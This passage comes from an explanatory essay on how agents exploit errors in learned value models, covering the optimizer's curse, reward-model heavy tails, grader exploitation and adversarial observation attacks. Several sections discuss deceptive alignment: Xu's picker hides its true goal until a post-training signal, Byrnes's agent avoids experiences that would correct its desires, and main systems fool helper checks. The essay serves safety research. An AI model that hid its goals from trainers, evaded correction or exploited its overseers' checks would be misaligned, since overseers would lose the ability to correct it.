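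The chance level also shows how randomness can make a selector keep choosing the same level indefinitely. The critic can't improve its forecast there, but every outcome differs from that forecast by 0.5. Once the critic's errors on all other levels have fallen below 0.5, the original method would rank the chance level first and give it about nine draws in ten from then on. Jiang and colleagues warn that selection may collapse onto a few levels unless a level's score falls as the agent revisits it, and the chance level's score never falls. Learnability has the same problem, since it gives the chance level 0.25, the highest possible score, though Rutherford and colleagues restrict the measure to tasks without randomness. PAIRED's regret estimate is also vulnerable. If the antagonist plays the chance level five times, its best return will almost certainly be 1, and the estimated regret comes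 to about 0.47.

Measuring regret perfectly would solve this problem but not a related one, in which the agent lacks information. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors, and the agent may open only one. The best policy for each level opens the right door, so an agent that can't tell the doors apart has a true regret of 0.5 however long it trains. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses this as regret stagnation. In either case, the selector uses training time on levels where the agent can't improve, leaving less for errors it could correct.

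### A proxy that is right 99 percent of the time

When a system's proxy for its designers' objective rarely differs from that objective, ordinary training may barely correct the difference. Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, considers stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network through many small adjustments that improve its performance. Early in training, the proxy matches the objective poorly, so bringing it closer improves performance a lot. Once the two agree in 99 percent of cases, further correction helps only in the remaining 1 percent. Xu concludes that the last part of the correction will take a very long time.

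This argument assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If the proxy fails in 1 percent of cases but each failure causes 100 times the ordinary loss, the average loss is the same as if it failed every time with an ordinary loss. The argument is most convincing for errors that are rare and cause little loss during training, like the shop's camera error before customers noticed it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested how rare the disagreements have to be. In one of its simulated tasks, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that always heads for the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of mazes, always heading for the corner lowers the average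 return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

With random mazes, the mouse kept the wrong goal until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of them. The figure was similar in a task with keys and chests, but in a third task 1 percent was enough to correct the goal. So at Xu's 99 percent, the outcome depends on the task, at least in these small simulations.

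Selecting mazes by estimated regret lowered the share of revealing mazes needed to teach the mouse the right goal. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese isn't where the mouse goes, so the selector chooses such mazes more often. When they made up 1 percent of the original mix, every regret-based method taught the mouse the right goal. In the keys-and-chests task, however, one regret-based method did worse than random selection. It estimated the best possible return on a level from the best return the agent had achieved there. Because the agent rarely did well on the revealing levels by chance, the method underestimated its regret. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, their most flexible method worked in all three tasks, even with only one revealing level in 100,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume throughout that the reward is correct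 on the revealing levels.

Xu suggests a similar remedy, giving the example of an apple-picking system that has learned to take round red things off trees. Trainers could show it red ornaments, lightbulbs and tomatoes, and choose new examples as its proxy changes. If 1 tree in 100 carries ornaments and the trainers raise this to 50 in 100, the system loses fifty times as much reward through the mistake, and the pressure to correct it rises accordingly. Developers have applied the same idea to Go programs and language models.

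But Xu argues that these counterexamples do not favour a system that wants apples over one that only pretends to. Suppose the picker still wants round red things, understands that it is in training, and expects that taking an ornament now would lead the trainers to change what it wants. It would then leave the ornaments alone until training ended. This part of the argument seems right for any method that judges only behaviour. Two systems that act identically on every training example earn the same reward and have the same regret, so such a method cannot tell them apart. Xu adds that a steady supply of counterexamples might even teach the system to understand the trainers' objective better, and so to get better at pretending to share it.

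A regret-based selector could still expose the picker if it could build a level that the picker mistook for the world after training. Xu gives the factorisation of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored, as an example of a signal that avoids this. Trainers who don't know the factors can't put them in a level, so a system could wait until it saw them.

Whether such a system would arise is much less certain. It would need an objective that reaches beyond the current training episode, knowledge of how training works, and some belief that pretending will protect its objective. Xu concedes that a system which cared only about the current episode would have no reason to pretend. A commenter on the essay replies that a network begins with no goal and would meet the counterexamples before it developed long-term goals or understood its situation. The counterexamples would therefore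 keep the wrong goal from forming, in this commenter's view. Another commenter thinks the outcome depends on the order in which these abilities appear.

Xu expects a model that learns to predict text to learn early about training, because it will read about how such models are trained. This weakens the reply for language models, which read a great deal before reward-based training begins, but it doesn't explain where a long-term goal would come from. Neither side has experimental evidence on this point. Xu gives a numerical example in which pretending develops first, but Xu made up its growth curves for illustration.

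### Updating an agent's desires too little or too much

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how an agent can preserve its errors without having to pretend, by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for a similar reason, so as not to become addicted, and calls this strategy deliberate incomplete exploration. The result is the same as in the hot stove effect, except that the agent foresees the correction and deliberately avoids it. Whether this is good depends on whether the desires it preserves are good.

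In other cases, even repeated experience may not correct an estimate. If just thinking about spiders frightens someone, every encounter with a harmless spider is unpleasant, and the fear seems justified each time. Byrnes takes this example from Scott Alexander's writing on trapped priors.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with a hypothetical future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, with one process that learns how the world works and another that adjusts the system's desires to predict reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward, including its flaws. If human approval is part of the reward, the system may learn to value forcing people to approve. Designers could stop the second process early, but then the system's desires would depend on what it happened to experience first. Byrnes considers it a more serious danger that these desires would also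 rest on concepts such as human flourishing, which may not apply clearly in unfamiliar situations.

The shop example shows why no single stopping time is likely to work. Suppose the agent overvalues camera trade-ins and correctly estimates that forged banknotes are worthless, but receives reward for accepting them. Stopping training now would leave it losing money on cameras, while further training would correct that error but teach it to value forged banknotes. The owner needs to update some estimates and freeze others, which requires knowing where the reward is wrong.

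Byrnes also favours selective updating over a single stopping time, and sees human compassion as a model for it. On this account, people learn to recognise what others feel when those people are present, and the learning pauses when they are absent. People therefore don't unlearn their concern for absent friends, even though harming those friends would bring no immediate penalty. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes offers no design that would do the same for an AI.

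Stopping training early could help if a system learns what its designers meant before it learns the flaws in the reward, but Byrnes doubts that learning happens in that order. The rule "don't get caught misleading people" may be no harder to learn than "don't mislead people", and it is more directly connected to the annoyance people show when they discover a deception. If a system learns the worse rule first, stopping early will preserve it.

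## When the agent's own planning exploits its value model

An agent's own planning can exploit errors that remain after training, even if no customer or opponent finds them. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will favour options it overestimates, because an overestimate makes an option more likely to be chosen. This happens even if each estimate is right on average, and it usually gets worse as the agent considers more options.

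### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, an analyst compares three options that are each worth 0. The errors in the analyst's estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This average shortfall grows to 1.54 with ten options, about 2.5 with 100, and about 3.2 with 1,000.

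The curse does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. If the estimate of $b$ is correct on average, the right side averages 0, so the disappointment on the left side averages at least 0.

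The curse is weaker when errors are correlated. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high three times out of four, and on average it exceeds the true value by 0.5. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average excess is 0. Value models tend to make similar errors about similar options, so a planner that considers only small variations on one plan probably has less error to exploit than one that compares very different plans.

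The curse also weakens when some options are clearly better than others. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.)

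A large disappointment doesn't imply a large loss, because disappointment is largest when all options are equally good, and then no choice is worse than another. Suppose instead that the true values also follow a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any estimate is then real value and half is error. The best-looking of 100 options has an average estimate of 3.55 and an average value of 1.77. The agent gets only half of what it expected, but an agent that chose at random would average 0.

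Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking high estimates towards what one would have expected beforehand. In this example the agent should halve every estimate. That removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking, so the agent makes the same choice. The choice can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. If the errors for one option have a standard deviation of 3, the agent should keep only a tenth of its estimate. An estimate of 6 for that option shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 3 for an ordinary option shrinks to 1.5. An agent that compared the raw estimates would choose the less reliable option, even though its expected value is lower.

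As Ben-Haim points out, someone has to supply these probabilities. If the agent is wrong about how reliable its estimates are, a wide search will tend to find the options it is most overconfident about.

### Rare but very large errors

In the example with normal errors, a wider search still helps because the chosen option's true value keeps rising with the number of options, though more slowly than its estimate. If a few errors are very large, a wider search may no longer help.

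Suppose the estimates are exactly right for 999 options in 1,000, and the remaining one is overestimated by an amount drawn uniformly from between 10 and 1,000. The average size of the error is then about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the normally distributed errors. But once the search includes an overestimated option, the agent almost certainly picks it, and its true value is on average no better than that of an option chosen at random.

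| Options considered | True value of the choice, normal errors | True value of the choice, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The agent with rare large errors does better when there are few options, because nearly all its estimates are perfect. Someone who tested it on choices among 100 options would conclude that it was the better planner, but with 10,000 options it does only about as well as choosing at random.

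*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out which kinds of error have this effect. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme. So if the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a very high estimate usually results from a very large error.

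An agent might accept any option whose estimated value is above some threshold. If the tail of the errors is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to that of an option chosen at random. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and true values have no upper limit, the average rises without limit instead. The proofs of both results assume that an option's error is independent of its true value.

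Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. If training raises a response's probability from $q$ to a much larger but still small $\alpha$, the divergence is roughly $\alpha \ln(\alpha/q)$.

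Suppose the original model's responses receive a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ (a heavy tail), and training raises this probability to $10/t$. The average reward rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence from the original model is only about 0.01 at $t = 10{,}000$ and about 0.0002 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The trained model can therefore collect a large reward with almost no penalty by very rarely giving a vastly overrated response. If the original probability were $e^{-t}$ (a light tail), the divergence would stay near 10 however large $t$ was.

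A model trained under such a penalty could therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than the original. It could also earn a high reward in other ways, and Kwa and colleagues think the outcome would depend on how training proceeds. They also tested two small reward models and found mostly light tails. In one test, they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They separately searched for inputs with high ratings and found none worth exploiting in this way. Producing the best of these inputs 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13.

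Light-tailed rewards make heavy-tailed errors unlikely, but Kwa and colleagues warn that errors and true values are probably not independent in practice, and that later reward models may behave differently. A sample of 16,000 responses also can't show how a reward model scores the one-in-a-billion response that a stronger search might find.

### Overestimation during learning

In Q-learning, the curse affects what the agent learns as well as what it chooses. The target of each update includes the value of the best action in the next state. The agent doesn't know which action that is, so it uses the highest estimate, which tends to be too high.

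Thrun and Schwartz analysed this in 1993. If the next state offers $m$ equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates are independent and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the target is too high by an average of

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With four actions, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.594. The overestimate becomes part of the earlier state's estimate and of the next target. If the same thing happens in every state, the estimates drift upwards until they are too high by $0.594/(1-0.99)$, or 59.4, even though no single error was larger than 1.

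In 2010, Van Hasselt proposed a remedy called Double Q-learning. The agent keeps two sets of estimates and learns them from different experience. It uses one set to choose the action that looks best and the other to estimate how much that action is worth. If the first set overestimates an action by chance, the second is not especially likely to overestimate it too. Van Hasselt tested this on roulette, where the agent could walk away or place any of 170 one-dollar bets, each losing about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with a standard schedule of step sizes valued every bet at more than 20 dollars, while Double Q-learning had no significant overestimates.

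The double estimator does not correct every value error. Van Hasselt proved that it can underestimate the value of the best action, and it helps only as far as the errors in the two sets differ. If the shop agent kept two value models and neither had been trained on old cameras, both would extrapolate from ordinary camera sales, so the second would not correct the first one's error.

### Planners that exploit a learned world model

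Some agents plan by trying out actions in a learned world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. Their estimate of a plan's value then depends on both the world model and the value model, and errors in either can make a plan look better than it is.

In *World Models* (2018), for example, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, letting it practise only inside a neural network that had learned to predict the game. The agent found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from ever shooting. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the predicted game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than an agent that acted at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random, the exploit became unreliable. At the best level of randomness, the agent survived for an average of 918 steps in the predicted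 game and 1,092 in the real one.

An agent that keeps practising in the real game would soon find out that the monsters do shoot. In offline learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, perhaps because experiments would be dangerous, so it gets no new experience to correct an overestimate. Researchers therefore make the agent pessimistic about options that the records cover poorly. *Conservative Q-Learning* (2020) by Kumar and colleagues, for example, lowers the estimates of actions that look good to the agent but are rare in the data.

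A simple version shows why pessimism helps. Suppose the error for option $x$ is at most $b(x)$, which may be small for familiar options and large for others. The agent chooses the option $p$ for which $\hat v(x) - b(x)$ is highest. If $x^*$ is the best option, then

$$v(p) \;\ge\; \hat v(p) - b(p) \;\ge\; \hat v(x^*) - b(x^*) \;\ge\; v(x^*) - 2\,b(x^*)$$

So the agent loses at most $2b(x^*)$, no matter how wrong it is about the other options. An agent that simply takes the highest estimate lacks this protection. Suppose the shop agent knows that its forecasts for familiar deals are within 2 dollars of the truth, and that its forecasts for camera trade-ins could be off by 40. If it forecasts 10 dollars for both kinds of deal, it would count the familiar deals as worth 8 and accept them, and count the trade-ins as worth −30 and refuse them.

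The drawback of pessimism is the hot stove effect, since the agent also refuses good deals of unfamiliar kinds. The method also requires a $b(x)$ that is large enough everywhere the planner might search. If the agent wrongly believed its camera forecasts were as accurate as its other forecasts, pessimism would not protect it.

### Search in language models

A language model can search too, by writing many answers, or many next steps of an answer, and letting a learned verifier choose among them. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this with simply sampling answers repeatedly, using two models with about 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Verifier-guided search did better with few samples, but its lead shrank as the number grew, and it eventually fell behind. The verifiers ranked wrong answers above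 right ones and sometimes discarded every correct line of reasoning. In a step-by-step search, underestimates also do harm, because the search never returns to a correct partial answer it has discarded.

Huang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when a reward model chose among complete answers, and they proposed a remedy based on pessimism. Their method samples from the answers that score above a threshold, and favours higher-scoring ones, instead of always taking the top answer. They prove that its performance doesn't decline as the number of candidates grows. But its performance still depends on how often the original model produces good answers, a limit they proved for all methods.

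These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and better verifiers would presumably move the turning point to larger searches. The turning point depends on the verifier and the problems, so the success of a smaller search doesn't show that a larger one is still below it.

### Turner's two children

In 2022, Alex Turner drew a more general conclusion from the optimizer's curse, arguing that designers should not build an agent whose goal is to get high ratings from a grader. He imagines two ways a boy could turn out when his mother wants him to work hard at school and behave well. Evaluation-child wants to carry out plans that his mother would rate highly, and consults his mental model of her, while value-child wants to work hard and behave well.

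At first the two behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and evaluation-child's model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. He starts working a little less and spending more time near the gym. Once he is far more intelligent, he might discover that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He has no reason to dismiss this as a mistake, because all he wants is a high rating.

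The child never tampers with his mother, and the grader could just as well be a formula that the agent uses internally to compare plans. Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent planner to exploit even a grader for making diamonds or petting dogs if it can search a large enough range of real-world plans, so he doesn't attribute the problem to the complexity of human values.

His argument applies only to agents whose main or only goal is a high rating. A man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is rating his plans, but he isn't looking for the plan with the highest possible rating.

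Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't find its errors. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan and even the agent's whole training history, and it could reject plans that would make the agent more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Turner replies that checking a plan is not easier than making one if the planner knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. The experiments with verifiers support Turner on today's graders of finished answers, but they are much weaker evidence about a grader with the access Shah describes.

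### Whether slightly wrong values are safer than a slightly wrong grader

Turner thinks value-child is in much less danger, because his values shape his plans and he doesn't search for the plan that activates them most strongly. Turner defines a value as anything that influences decisions in certain situations. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when it is in view or planning to get some when hungry. A person without the habit of salivating at the word "candy" would still like candy and get it. Similarly, one student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. On this view, values can be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster.

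Shah replies that any AI able to do very useful things must produce strongly selected plans, whatever goes on inside it. If the process that gives the AI its values goes slightly wrong, its plans will be strongly selected for something slightly different from what people wanted. The mother might get "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah also argues that considering only two or three plans at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because those plans were not random and one has to ask what produced them.

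Turner thinks Shah is extending a worry about graders to a case where it doesn't apply, because the agent's values guide its optimisation and nothing optimises against them. Shah answers that this is why wrong values are dangerous. He agrees that an agent can lose one habit and still want diamonds, but he worries that the trainers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it. The agent might then learn to value such pictures and put all its intelligence into making them.

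Both seem right about the errors they discuss. Losing a few habits resembles approximate alignment, but valuing pictures of diamonds is proxy alignment, where the errors can be enormous.

Byrnes makes a related objection. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to make diamonds. An agent that maximises ratings pursues diamonds as the grader understands them, and an agent with its own values pursues diamonds as it understands them itself. Either understanding may differ from the programmer's. If the second agent finds a strange way to satisfy its own understanding, the programmer will call this an exploit, but the agent may see it as a clever new way of making diamonds. Byrnes says Turner's account avoids this conflict only by leaving out the programmer.

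After a discussion with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified that he objects only to agents whose main goal is the rating. This narrows his claim but does not answer Byrnes's point, because the strange plan is still an exploit by the programmer's standard even though it involves no error by the agent's own values.

### Diamonds and Liemonds

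In a later exchange on the forum LessWrong, two commenters argued about whether an agent would search for such plans. The first imagined "Liemonds", fake diamonds that the agent's value model counts as real but that are much cheaper to make. If a Liemond costs a hundredth as much as a diamond, the same budget produces a score 100 times as high. The agent is reflective enough to avoid thoughts that might deceive it, such as simulating a hostile superintelligence. But it has no reason to avoid research on Liemonds, because they are an excellent discovery by its own values.

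The second commenter asks why the agent would think of Liemonds. In training it got reward for making diamonds, so it learned to notice and pursue whatever leads to diamonds. Making Liemonds takes different steps, and nothing in training encouraged the agent to think about those. The commenter compares the agent to someone who generates 10,000 images with a model trained on photographs of faces and keeps the ones a face classifier scores highest. The images kept would probably all be faces, even though a direct search for the highest score would turn up meaningless patterns.

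The first commenter answers that an intelligent agent will think of things it never encountered in training. A person who values saving lives might think of freezing people's heads and later uploading their minds to a computer, although nothing like that existed when the person learned to care about lives. A system in use will also encounter opportunities that the training environment didn't contain.

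They nearly agree about one type of agent. If an agent searches through possible futures and picks the action that leads to the highest output of its value function, the second commenter accepts that it is optimising for that output. But the second commenter expects capable agents to set themselves goals in the world, such as getting diamonds, and plan towards those instead.

Much therefore depends on where an agent's options come from. If it mostly generates plans like those that worked in training, badly overestimated plans will stay nearly as rare as they were then, and the frequency ratio will stay small where the value model is wrong. The example with rare large errors shows how much this can matter, since the same estimates are harmless when the agent chooses among 100 options but ruinous when it chooses among 10,000. But the agents most useful for finding new solutions would have to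 generate plans unlike any in their training, and the face generator doesn't show how safe those plans would be.

### Whether a reflective agent would avoid fooling itself

Turner adds that an intelligent agent can think about how it thinks. An agent that wants diamonds can foresee that searching every conceivable plan would probably lead it to one that looks good but would produce few diamonds. It therefore has a reason to search differently, for instance by studying how diamonds form and avoiding lines of thought that seem likely to mislead it. An agent that wants only high ratings has no such reason, because a misleading plan with a high rating gives it what it wants.

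Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, doubts that this is enough protection. People already plan reflectively and consider few options at a time, yet they regularly adopt dangerous ideologies, including some they invent themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then come across such ideas at least as often. Turner responds that in most of these cases other people had shaped the ideas to win converts, so the cases are poor evidence about an agent thinking alone. He accepts that dangerous thoughts may be more common than he had assumed, but asks how large the risk is, which neither of them has estimated.

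Dai also worries that if wide searches find better plans, an agent that avoids them may lose to a competitor that uses them. Turner thinks the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan wastes effort defending itself against the misleading ones. The results for search in language models partly fit both views, since a wider search helped up to a point and then hurt.

Shah doubts that reflection favours one design over the other. He describes an agent that wants diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in them. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as one, so it too must guard its idea of a diamond against the plans it comes up with. An agent that wants high ratings might be just as careful. Before putting electrodes into its own brain to make itself feel successful, it might study whether it would still be the same agent afterwards.

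Reflection should help most with mistakes that the agent would recognise by its own standards, such as an incorrect forecast that it can check. It gives the agent no reason to correct the value it places on Liemonds, unless the agent also wants to know what its designers meant.

Turner concedes that an agent's values may also work against each other. A desire for luxury might lead the agent to consider buying a golden laptop and to dwell on how the purchase supports the economy, so that its concern for others favors the purchase too. In people this is called motivated reasoning. Turner expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find some compromise among their values that prevents it, but offers no evidence that they would.

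### An exploitable main system and an exploitable helper

The damage from a value error depends on which system makes it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that developers use to train or check it. Helper systems include reward models and tools that look for signs of deception inside a network.

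The essay presents exploitable helpers as a bigger concern than an exploitable main system. Someone may still trick a main system that has the right goals, but that system has reason to repair the weakness and might be able to. If the main system learns to exploit its helper, it may come out of training with the wrong goals, and then it has no reason to repair the flaw. Likewise, in the story of the two children, the mother is a helper in both cases, and a flaw in her judgement can give value-child the wrong values while he is growing up, even if he never thinks about her ratings afterwards.

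The paper estimates the risk for several methods based on how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive would be. It describes these judgements as subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debates between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
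| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation extended by letting copies of a model consult each other | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only test or inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system has a strong incentive to fool the helper when training maximises the helper's ratings. Training by imitation gives it little incentive to fool anyone, but according to the essay, imitation tends to stop at about human ability. Copies of a model that consult each other have a strong incentive to avoid questions whose answers would mislead them, but an error in one answer can spread to every answer that depends on it.

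The claim that an exploitable main system is less dangerous holds only if the system survives long enough to repair itself. The shop could recover from four bad trade-ins, but an agent in charge of something irreplaceable might lose it before repairing the error.

Testing a system only after training weakens the incentive to exploit the test's errors but doesn't remove it. If developers abandon training runs that fail and adjust their settings until one passes, they are still selecting for systems that pass, and some may pass only because of those errors.

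## Inputs built to mislead a value model

Both a customer with an old camera and a planner comparing its options exploit errors by choosing among situations that already exist. An attacker can also alter an ordinary situation until the value model misjudges its value. The altered situation is called an adversarial input, and the change can be too small for a person to notice.

### How small changes add up

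Suppose the shop agent judges cameras from photographs that consist of 1,000 brightness values. Its value model multiplies each value by a weight, which is either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A photograph of a scratched camera gets an estimate of −0.4, so the agent refuses the deal. The seller then changes every brightness value by 0.01, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. Each change adds only 0.001 to the estimate, but they all push the same way:

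$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

The estimate rises to 0.6, and the agent accepts.

If the seller had tossed a coin for the direction of each change, about half would have raised the estimate and half would have lowered it. The estimate would typically have moved by about 0.03, and the chance of it moving by even 0.2 would have been less than one in a billion. A value model can therefore look stable in every test with random noise and still be easy to shift deliberately.

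With $n$ inputs and weights of equal size, deliberate changes move the estimate $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random changes of the same size typically do. An attacker's advantage over random error therefore grows as the inputs become more detailed.

A neural network often behaves almost linearly when its input changes only slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues developed in 2014, relies on this. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a small increase in each input number would affect the network's output, and then shifts every number by the same small amount, up or down, whichever is harmful. Later attacks repeat this in smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

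### Changing what an agent observes

In 2017, two groups independently tried such attacks on agents that play video games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) covered four Atari games and three learning algorithms. All the agents were vulnerable, though those trained with two of the algorithms were somewhat more resistant. Inputs built against one agent also worked on agents trained separately or with a different algorithm, so an attacker may not need access to the target's internals.

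Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, trained an agent to play Pong from images of 42 by 42 pixels. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected its play, but crafted changes of 0.001 were enough to disrupt it. Altering only every tenth frame had little effect. The attack was much more effective when the attacker read the agent's value model and altered a frame only if the estimate was above 1.4, which meant that the agent was close to scoring, even though this altered about as many frames per episode (120, compared with 125).

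An attacker who times the attack this way relies on the value model being accurate, because poor estimates would lead to attacks at the wrong moments.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a general form, the state-adversarial decision process. The true state is $s$, but the attacker shows the agent a different state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, for example all states whose sensor readings differ from the true ones by at most 0.05. The agent chooses its action for $\hat s$, while the reward and the next state still depend on $s$. Against the most harmful attacker, the value of a state is

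$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\tilde V(s')\,\big]$$

In an ordinary decision process, some policy is best in every state at once. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can fail under attack, since a policy that protects one state may have to give up value in another. They also proved that the attacker can reduce the value of a state by at most

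$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $D$ is the most that a permitted alteration can change the agent's action probabilities. This bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800, while no agent can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below about 0.005.

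### Attacks on the estimate and attacks on the action

A Q-learning agent takes whichever action has the highest estimated value, so attacking its value estimates is nearly the same as attacking its choice of action. Zhang and colleagues let an attacker change each pixel by at most one of 255 brightness steps. An ordinarily trained agent's average score in Pong fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. In another game, Freeway, it fell from 34 to 0.

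An actor-critic agent needs its critic only for training, so misleading the critic afterwards need not change what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks on simulated walking robots, and these are the average scores of agents with no special defence:

| How the attacker chose the false readings | One-legged robot | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
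| At random | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| To get the lowest estimate from the critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| To change the action as much as possible | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| To trigger the action with the lowest value, by the attacker's own value model | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

Lowering the critic's estimate hurt only the one-legged robot. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this attack finds readings that the critic scores low, and those readings don't necessarily make the agent act badly. In the most damaging attack in the table, the attacker watches the agent, learns a separate value model of its behaviour, and uses that model to find the worst action it can provoke. Again, the attacker benefits from accurate values. Correcting the agent's value model would not make this attack rarer, so by the test used here it exploits the policy rather than the value model.

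*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) proves that if the policy is optimal, an attacker who pushes the policy away from its usual action finds the same inputs as one who minimises the action's value.

An attacker can also mislead an agent whose value model and policy contain no errors, because the agent can know the exact value of every state and still be wrong about which state it is in. Zhang and colleagues describe a three-state world in which the attacker makes each state look like another. The policy that would normally be best then earns nothing, while a random policy still earns something because it ignores what it sees. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) therefore proposes that the agent consider which true states could lie behind an observation and choose an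 action that does reasonably well across them.

### What robust training does to the values

Zhang and colleagues found that attacking an agent during training, the obvious defence, could ruin its performance. After ordinary training, the one-legged robot scored 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the worst one. When they attacked it in half of its training steps, it scored only 174 even without an attack. They did better by penalising the agent whenever a permitted alteration would change its action. The robot then scored 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the worst one.

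Later work is less encouraging about what such training achieves. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that early robust methods did not hold up against stronger attacks. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), a 2023 study found that even the best robust agents of the time remained vulnerable to other kinds of alteration. Belaire and colleagues found that training an agent to keep its actions stable makes attacks less likely to get through, but those that do are still effective. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training against overly aggressive attacks can make the task unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing.

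*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) presents evidence that such training can even make the value model worse. Korkmaz took Q-learning agents for three Atari games and, in a random fraction of states, forced them to take their second-rated or lowest-rated action. The table shows the share of their score the agents lost, averaged over all fractions from none to every state.

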